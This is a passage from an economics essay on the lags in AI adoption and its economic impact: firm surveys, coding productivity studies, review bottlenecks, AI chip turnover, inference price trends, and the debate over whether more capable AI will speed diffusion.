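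Earlier Census figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which could leave out AI used in marketing. Figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that slightly under 10% of firms answered yes to the old question before the change, so much of the apparent jump to 18% probably came from the new wording.

AI use as measured by the new question grew slowly at first. Bonney and colleagues estimated that it was still about 18% in April 2026, although firms expected it to reach about 22% by the autumn. Such expectations have been accurate before. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and roughly that many were by the end of June.

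### Why worker surveys give higher figures

Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment. Both figures are higher than those for business functions because employees sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. The manager who fills in the Census form may not know that an employee drafts letters with a personal chatbot account, or may not count it as the firm's use. A survey of workers includes this use. It also gives each worker equal weight, so large employers, which are more likely to use AI, count for more than they do in the 18% figure.

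Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed employed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code). The share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six.

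The figures for single tasks are lower. The share of workers using AI was above 20% for only two tasks in five, and above 70% for none. A worker who uses AI for one task out of ten counts as a user in the occupation figures, but AI can directly affect only that tenth of the job. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

### Heavier use after adoption

The most detailed data on how heavily companies use AI come from a provider, OpenAI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two worked on the study as its paid contractors.

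The number of tokens the product generated for these organisations rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, the number rose about fourfold. If total use in June 2025 was 1, existing adopters added about 3 and new adopters added about 3, so about half of the growth would not show up in a count of adopters.

Tokens measure how much text a model produces, not how much work gets done. If employees send twice as many messages and a new model gives answers that are twice as long, tokens rise fourfold. Chatterji and colleagues did not measure productivity. Their data also leave out personal accounts and other companies' AI products, so some of the growth may have come from employees moving their existing use to the company's account.

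Six months after adoption, more than half of active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half for technical digital work. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. The people who would have to approve a redesign of the work therefore seem to have less experience with the tool than their junior staff.

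### Little sign of redesigned work

There is less evidence on redesigned work, because no survey counts redesigned workplaces directly. The Census answers suggest that most firms have left jobs much as they were. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with existing tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. 2% of firms had cut employment because of AI.

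Spending follows the same pattern. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior financial executives at American firms for *AI, productivity, and work*. Subscriptions, outside services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with at least 500 employees. Hardware and software built in-house made up the rest. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions and changes nothing else is much like the Connecticut textile mill that put an electric motor in its basement and kept its old shafts and belts. That may be the right choice, as it was for the mill, but the company should expect only part of the possible gain.

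Some firms were better prepared to adopt AI than others. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied firms that competition for workers had pushed into offering remote work during the pandemic. Where this competition raised the remote share of a firm's job advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021–22, the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 was 0.4 points higher. Schubert argues that remote work made firms put their data and processes online and hire people who could manage new technology, which later made AI cheaper to adopt.

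Remote work's effect on AI adoption is not a clear case of complementary investment, even though the firms all had access to the same models. The effect was stronger at firms that later ordered employees back to the office. Schubert suggests that these firms found remote work unproductive and turned to AI partly for that reason. If so, remote work increased their need for AI as well as making it easier to adopt. Job advertisements also measure a firm's hiring plans, not how much its employees use AI.

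Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern among public companies. Those that had spent more per employee on administration, sales and research by 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise later. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, the link with administration and sales spending was weaker and could be due to chance. If preparation does matter, this lag would be spread out, because firms will finish reorganising at different times even if they start with the same model on the same day.

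### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia (summarised in Brookings, 2026). About 70% of their firms actively used AI, but about 90% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected noticeable effects over the next three.

The 70% figure is far above the Census Bureau's 18%. Brookings warns that business AI surveys differ in how they define use and choose firms, and that many are not nationally representative. Even if 70% is too high, it makes the lack of results more striking, because it implies that most firms reporting no effect already had access.

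The executives averaged only about an hour and a half of AI use a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, they would save another hour and a half, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Other employees may use AI more, but a saving of this size would be hard to notice in a company's revenue, particularly if people spend the extra time on something else. The question also covered three years, and a firm that adopted AI in 2025 would have had little time to benefit.

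Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated from the answers that it had raised labour productivity by about 0.6% in 2025. The executives expected changes that would add about 1.8% in 2026. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. If nine firms in ten saw no effect and the tenth gained 6%, the average would be 0.6%.

When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about productivity, they reported larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Quality may have improved in ways that customers haven't paid for yet, or executives may overestimate a technology they have just bought. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

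### More code than finished software

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves a record at every step, so software offers the best evidence on how much of the extra activity turns into output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

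The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete a whole task alone. Together they had the following estimated effects:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
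| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Some of the difference may come from the measures. An agent can write long-winded code, so line counts exaggerate how much useful work it did. A release can also contain more new features than before, in which case the count of releases understates the gain.

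Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They describe each stage with a formula that combines the work arriving from the stage before, X, with human effort, H. If both equal 1 before AI arrives and both carry the same weight, the stage's output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

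The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it were zero, extra code would be worthless without extra review. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the code with no change in human effort then raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. If a second stage of human work follows, the gain from doubling the code falls from 21% to 9%.

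(The equal weights are only for illustration, and agents now help with some of the later stages too, so the real losses along the way are smaller.)

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to attract users. The figures also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could be where more of the benefit lies.

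Two other studies find more activity without establishing much more output. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised code contributions by 3.6%. If programmers had written as much as before and AI's code had all been additional, contributions would have risen by 41%. Most of the AI's code must therefore have replaced code that people would have written anyway. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that the number of new Python packages has grown faster since coding agents arrived in early 2025, but warns that such counts don't measure how much usable software people produced or show whether agents caused the increase.

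### Ten months to double one company's code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so few firms would offer better conditions for AI.

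The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, to about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice its earlier level after nine.

The company's average rose gradually because developers started on different dates and each developer's gain took months to build up. The different start dates alone would have made the rise gradual, even if each developer had doubled output on the first day. A new model that reaches every user at once does not remove either delay.

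The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The main estimate, which compares developers within the same calendar month, is a 46% gain at the level of use reached in April 2026. An alternative method puts the average gain after adoption at 14%, but it may count some of AI's effect as part of the general rise in early 2026. Spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 per person in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

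Old code seems to have limited the benefit much as old factory buildings did. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also used more modern programming tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same people.

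The company responded by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%. These changes are equivalent to increasing H in the formula above, and without them the company would probably have missed its target.

Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, so the new process did not cause a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure misses slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. If those problems are serious, some of the doubling comes at the expense of future productivity. A pull request is also an intermediate product, and nobody has published figures on how many more features this company's customers received.

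### Losses before gains in factories

The best evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first, and did better only later. Adopters also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and reduced their workforces.

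Uncounted investment may explain part of the early losses, as it did in the J-curve for computers. But the rise in half-finished goods suggests that production was also running less smoothly, which would be a real loss even if all investment were counted.

These results apply only loosely to language models. The data predate ChatGPT, and they concern AI used in physical production, where a bad prediction can delay a whole production line. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions risks little and can cancel them next month, so it has less reason to expect an early slump. It may also miss the later gains, if those came from the disruptive changes. The results apply better to a bank that rebuilds its loan approvals around a language model, because mistakes would interrupt its main business.

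A slump caused by language models would also be harder to see in national statistics. Most firms adopting AI still use it for a few tasks and have moved few people onto redesign projects, so uncounted investment by typical users is unlikely to be hiding a large gain in today's productivity figures.

### Slow reorganisation or limited AI

Small effects so far might mean that AI is not good enough yet. In that case, a better model could raise output within weeks, because existing users can switch to it quickly. If slow reorganisation is what holds firms back, a better model will add little until they have reorganised.

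There is good evidence that AI's effect depends partly on how capable the tools are. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms that had not invested in AI gave immature technology as one of their main reasons, along with untrained workers, privacy concerns and doubts about what AI could do. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools, and that the effects on developers followed the dates of major model launches. Brookings also cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, so spreading those tools faster would not have helped such programmers.

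The ChatGPT Enterprise data support the same conclusion. Organisations that had adopted in different quarters all increased their use faster in early 2026. If each organisation had needed a fixed time to learn, this faster growth should have started at different dates. A better product is the most natural explanation for the shared timing, although organisations may also have learned from each other's published successes.

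Other evidence is hard to explain by capability alone. Bick and colleagues found that people doing the same task, with the same AI products on the market, differed widely in whether they used them. People who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, as they would if learning to use it took a one-off effort. Clerical workers used AI less than their tasks would predict, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules, which a better model doesn't change.

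He and colleagues found that gains grow with experience, which seems to favour slow learning, but their data can't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Newer models arrived during the same months, and when the researchers tested for an effect in August 2025, a month with no major release, they found one as large as those for actual major releases.

The review bottleneck fits both explanations, limited AI capability and slow reorganisation. People review AI's code because it contains mistakes. But the company in the study also reorganised its work so that people reviewed less code by hand, without waiting for a flawless model.

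To separate the two, researchers could compare early and late adopters on the same date. Suppose a firm that adopted AI in early 2025 gained 5% in output at first and 20% a year later. Either explanation fits that firm, but they predict different results for a similar firm that has only just adopted:

| Output gain in early 2026 | If reorganisation is the limit | If capability is the limit |
|---|---|---|
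| Adopted in early 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| Adopted in early 2026 | 5% | 20% |

Late adopters may be less capable firms, or they may copy methods that early adopters worked out by trial and error. A large company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning teams to receive a newer model, help with redesigning their work, both, or neither, then comparing their finished products a year later. If the newer model helped mainly the teams that had redesigned their work, each explanation would be partly right.

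An easier test is to follow firms that keep the same model for a year, because a better model can't explain any further gains they make in that time. New companies are also informative because they have no old routines to change. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers. It would be more useful here to know whether they also produce more per worker with the same models. Finding out would require linking providers' records of AI use to companies' own sales and employment figures.

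## AI chips and data centres: equipment turnover in a fast-growing stock

When a firm starts using AI for more of its work, a data centre has to process the extra requests. A better model can run on existing chips, but a better chip helps only after someone buys and installs it. Steelmakers kept old furnaces in service for decades, but the replacement lag for AI chips is far shorter, mainly because companies are adding so many new ones.

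### Better software and better chips

Serving software, which divides a chip's time and memory among users' requests, is a disembodied improvement. When the free serving program vLLM came out in 2023, its developers reported it handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems on the same chips, without making users wait longer. While a model answers, the chip keeps a record of the conversation in memory, and earlier systems reserved more space for it than most conversations needed. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, doubling the number of requests it handles halves the cost per request, and its owner gets that saving as soon as the software is running.

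Improvements in chips, memory and networking are embodied in new equipment. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips barely changed between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Doubling performance per dollar halves the chip cost of a given calculation, but only for companies that buy the new chips.

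### How growth renews the stock

Suppose the installed stock of computing power multiplies by G each year and nobody retires any chips. For each unit in place a year ago there are now G units, of which G − 1 are new. The share installed in the past year is therefore

(G − 1)/G = 1 − 1/G.

If G is 2.5, the share is 60%. In a constant stock with a 20-year life it is 5%.

The actual stock has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025, which would make two thirds of it less than a year old by the end of the year. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

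Epoch AI's more recent figure of 2.5 is the yearly growth factor for the computing power of chips sold, not for the total stock, which is G. If the stock was 1 at the end of 2024 and 3 at the end of 2025, companies added 2 units in 2025. Adding 2.5 times as much in 2026 would bring the stock to 8, so G would be about 2.7. At that rate, a new type of chip that accounted for all additions would make up 90% of the stock in 2.3 years. Replacing 90% of a stock of evenly aged machines with 20-year lives would take 18 years.

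Nvidia's sales, for example, shifted largely from the A100 to the H100 within a year. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 accounted for 8% of the computing power Nvidia sold across the two generations in the third quarter of 2022, and 92% a year later. By the end of 2023, H100s made up about three quarters of the two generations' computing power sold since the start of 2022, though including A100s sold before then would lower that share. By comparison, side airbags took 15 years to become available in half of American cars.

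A slowdown in sales would raise the stock's average age even if nobody kept chips any longer than before. The table shows the share of computing power less than a year old at the end of each year, starting from the 2025 figures and still assuming no retirements. The middle column assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the average since 2023.

| | Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year | Spending on chips stays constant | Computing power sold stays constant |
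|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 63% | 50% | 40% |
| 2027 | 61% | 43% | 29% |
| 2028 | 60% | 39% | 22% |

Sales growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Still, spending can't keep rising at its recent pace for very long, because investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output.

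### How long chips stay in use

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it and report each year's portion as depreciation. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their equipment lasts longer than it does, since Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every two or three years. A shorter assumed lifetime raises annual depreciation and so lowers reported profits. If a company buys $60 billion of chips, depreciation is $10 billion a year over six years and $20 billion a year over three.

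Companies keep using old AI chips after new ones are released. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips are used to train the most advanced models for a median of 3.9 years after release, and remain in wide use after that. OpenAI rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips it uses stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

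Rental prices in 2026 are also evidence against very short chip lives. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that opened in 2024, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Two-year-old chips are therefore valuable during a shortage. Burry could still be right about what the same chips will earn in their fifth year if supply has caught up with demand by then.

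Running costs explain why an owner would keep an old chip working. As with furnaces, the owner compares the old chip's running cost with the full cost of a new one. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power and a rated draw of 400 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. One H100's worth of computing on A100s therefore takes about 2.5 kilowatts. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, needs about a third as much power for the same computing. Suppose electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new chips and their facilities cost $20,000 for each H100's worth of computing, which the owner must recover over five years at 8% interest.

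| Cost per hour of one H100's computing power | A100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.20 | $0.07 |
| Capital charge | already spent | $0.57 |
| Cost to compare | $0.20 | $0.64 |

Electricity would have to cost about 34 cents per kilowatt-hour, over four times as much, before it was worth scrapping the A100s to save power. Including repair and staff costs would lower that break-even price somewhat.

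When a data centre has no spare power, replacing chips that still work can be worthwhile. One megawatt can run A100s with the computing power of about 400 H100s, or B200s with the computing power of 1,200. If an H100's worth of computing rents for $2 an hour, the B200s bring in $1,600 an hour more, against a capital charge of about $680 an hour, so the owner gains by replacing the A100s. Old chips therefore stay in service when chips are scarce, but a shortage of power can lead owners to replace them if new ones are available.

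The date at which owners retire old chips currently has little effect on the average chip in use, because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock grows 2.7-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up only about 2% of it. If growth fell to 30% a year, they would make up 35%, and their retirement dates would matter about as much as those of cars.

### Sites, power and memory

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, assuming a delay of three to six months between sale and operation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. When the stock of computing power triples every year, about a quarter of it was sold in the previous three months, so even a short delay leaves many chips idle.

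Buildings take longer. According to *Trends in AI*, a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice as much by January 2028.

Chips can also sit in a warehouse because the site has no electricity. When Colossus 1 opened, it ran partly on mobile gas turbines while its owner waited for a larger grid connection. Other builders have tried to avoid the same wait, and by late 2025 the main turbine makers had orders for years ahead. Because of these long preparations, a year's spending is a poor guide to that year's new capacity. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that only part of the roughly $600 billion invested by the large cloud companies pays for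 computing power that comes online the same year. Much of the rest is spent on preparations for later years.

Memory supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. These chips need a special fast kind of memory that comes mostly from three companies. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, so they could get little more by outbidding other buyers. Memory makers had to expand production or divert it from ordinary memory, and prices rose for phones, cars and game consoles. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

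### Who gets a new model first

A delay in building a data centre can postpone a new model for everyone if the developer needs that data centre to train it. Once the model is trained, the provider can run it on chips already in use, and a shortage of chips limits how many people can use it and how much each person can use it.

Suppose a provider has just enough computing power to answer 100 million requests a day with its old model. The new model needs three times as much computing per request, and a small model needs a quarter as much. If the provider retires the old model and still answers every request, it can use the new model for 27 million requests and must use the small one for the other 73 million. If its computing power triples within a year and demand stays the same, it can use the new model for every request. If demand triples too, the new model can still handle only 27% of requests.

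Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted something like this in May 2026, expecting advanced models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. But it also expected small models to match the current best before long, so everyday users might not get worse answers than before. A scarce model is available on its release date to anyone willing to pay enough, unlike a model that a provider holds back for safety reasons. The lag therefore varies by use and is shortest for the most valuable uses.

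Supply has grown quickly, but demand may have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as chips' raw computing power did. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Researchers at an AI company are not typical users, but their demand shows how quickly heavy users can absorb new capacity.

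A successful provider can also take computing power from others, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. If the two leading companies started with a combined share of 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total stock.

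### The price of a fixed capability

The price of a given level of AI performance depends on chips, software, models and providers' profit margins. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which any model reached a given score on each of six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Prices for other scores fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with the fastest falls in the most recent year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Better chips explain little of any of these declines, because chip performance per dollar rises only about 1.5-fold a year.

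A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. If the price halves but the new model uses three times as many tokens, the same task costs 50% more. In a later estimate, from September 2026, Epoch AI tracked the cost of completing tasks and still found a 13-fold fall each year.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline. He estimates how posted prices per token vary with capability across all the models on sale, and then how the price at a given capability changes over time. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall. The estimate ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how he treats errors in measuring capability and whether he drops tests that may have leaked into models' training data.

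Tracking the cheapest model instead of all models explains only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among the more capable models fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on where he set the threshold. Which models are included seems to matter more. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the price at a given capability fell about 7-fold over a year, or about 22-fold when he gave more weight to the most-used models. That range includes Epoch AI's 13-fold decline, although these figures are per token and cover only one marketplace.

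Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate, because he had to apply token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months, and his data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the cost of a typical frontier task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. Spending per task can therefore rise while any given task gets cheaper. On tasks of the length that models complete successfully half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a person.

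In Zhu's data, the price of a given capability falls in steps, with half of the total decline coming in February and September 2025. The price fell by about 21% in September, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered his data. Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* similarly observes that developers of closed models tend not to change the prices of older ones. Zhu found no measurable fall from January to July 2026. Chip rents rose in those months, so the chip shortage may be the reason, but his margin of error allows a fall of up to 17%.

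A customer who keeps an old model misses most of the price cuts. Because customers switch at different times, the average price they pay falls more smoothly than the price available.

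## Whether more capable AI would remove the remaining lags

Today's AI takes effect slowly because companies are slow to reorganise around it and data centres take time to build. If AI could do more of the work of adapting companies to use it, some of these delays might shrink or disappear.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of the remaining lags to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and predict that its largest effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists their four steps: invention (such as a new way to train models), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (people and firms choosing the product) and diffusion (changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms). Their "diffusion" is narrower than the economists' term and corresponds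 roughly to retooling and complementary investment, plus changes in the law.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology states its economic claim most directly in a September 2025 guide, which says that diffusion barriers "won't be overcome through capability improvement". Its forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks people use slow diffusion to excuse models that aren't good enough. One heading in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". He developed the argument in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and a new employee may turn out badly. An AI that could do the job would be easier to take on, because it could read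 all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and once one copy had worked well, the company could add as many more as it wanted. If companies still prefer to hire people, the AI presumably can't do the job.

Patel accepts that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown". Amodei expects the spread of AI to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He thinks that once AI is as capable as he expects, revenue in the trillions could take one or two years to follow, or five at most. So all three positions include a lag, but they differ on whether it will last months, years or decades.

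Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's own revenue, which grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, reaching an annual rate of nearly $10 billion. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but it apparently sped up. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that the annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue growth shows how fast customers are buying AI, but it doesn't measure what they gain from it.

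### When the gain gets larger

A more capable AI would give companies a stronger reason to adopt it quickly. Amodei says some large companies took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and moved much faster than they had for Anthropic's ordinary models.

Hybrid corn gives a rough idea of how strong this effect might be. Griliches found that farmers adopted it about 1.5 times as fast where the gain was twice as large. If the same relationship held for AI, which is a big assumption, a tenfold increase in the gain would make adoption almost four times as fast, so a ten-year changeover would take about two and a half years.

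A change in the product can also remove a lag that looks like slow human behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They cite this as evidence that access is not the same as use. But they add that use rose sharply with GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. Most people had not been choosing the better model from a menu, and OpenAI could make that choice for them.

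### Learning that copies could share

Patel thinks the main missing capability is continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. For years he has tried to use language models for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates their work at about seven out of ten, but he can't coach them as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

Amodei thinks AI can gain most of the abilities it needs without continual learning. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, which he compares to days or weeks of human reading. By reading a company's code, a model can learn much of what a new programmer there would need to know. Patel replies that programming is unusual because so much of the knowledge it requires is written down. Amodei also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

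If more capable AI models can learn on the job, every copy of a model could use what any one copy has learned. Suppose a person needs six months, or about 1,000 working hours, to learn a job. A thousand copies working at once would collect that much experience in an hour. Companies that adopted late could start with the lessons of those that adopted early, so learning times would differ much less between companies.

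Some lessons take time however many copies of an AI are learning. For example, a company can't find out whether customers will renew a yearly contract until the renewal is due. Companies may also refuse to let competitors benefit from their experience. Narayanan argues in slides for the World Bank that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. If he is right, slow adoption also slows improvements in the technology.

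### Bun's 11-day rewrite

Old software can delay a company's switch to new technology for years. Around 1990, computer sites that had written much of their own software were slower to start moving away from mainframes. That lag would shrink if AI could rewrite old software cheaply.

A recent rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how quickly AI can rewrite existing software. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year, during which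 they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so he would never have attempted it without AI.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. Two copies that had not written a given piece of translated code checked it for faults. The first complete version had about 16,000 compile errors, which Claude fixed before starting on the tests. The work would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, or about 31 cents a line.

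Bun was close to an ideal case. Its tests make a million checks and are written in a third language, so they could be used on the Rust version exactly as they had been on the Zig version. Nobody had to decide what the new program should do, because it had to do the same things as the old one. Sumner knew the code thoroughly and had translated a large program by hand before. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet public.

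A company with a 30-year-old payroll program, by contrast, may have few tests for it, and the employees who knew why it treats some pensions differently may have retired. The company has to find out which of the program's behaviours are intentional before anyone can translate it safely. Bun's users also didn't have to change anything they did, whereas AT&T's customers had to learn to dial.

Releasing the new version took longer than writing it. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the 11 days of writing ended, Bun had not yet included the Rust version in a regular release, although Willison (2026) found that it was already running inside Claude Code, apparently on millions of devices. Even with this delay, the process was much faster than a year of rewriting by hand.

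### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe most knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has made the middle part, execution, much quicker, but people still decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

In the studies covered by a 2019 review, programmers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, programmers would get 1.1 times as much done at the low end of that range and about 2.6 times as much at the high end.

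Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI alone won't reduce the time spent deciding and delivering, but their argument depends partly on the faults of current models. They say teams must test and understand their code because today's AI is so unreliable. More reliable AI would need less checking, and the software company that doubled its code changes had already cut the share of them that people reviewed.

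They also argue that society can choose, through norms and laws, to keep people accountable even if AI no longer needs supervision. No improvement in AI could disprove this, because it is partly a recommendation. In the newsletter, they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

Amodei's estimate for Anthropic partly supports Patel. In early 2026 he thought coding models made the company perhaps 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic has excellent access to its own models and strong reasons to use them, so slow purchasing or sceptical managers can't explain the small gain. Better models probably caused the increase, although his figures are rough guesses and his company sells the models.

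### New firms

If established companies reorganise too slowly, new ones designed around AI could take their customers. Amodei says start-ups adopt a new tool many months before large companies do. A large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and its leaders have to justify the cost and plan how thousands of employees will use it.

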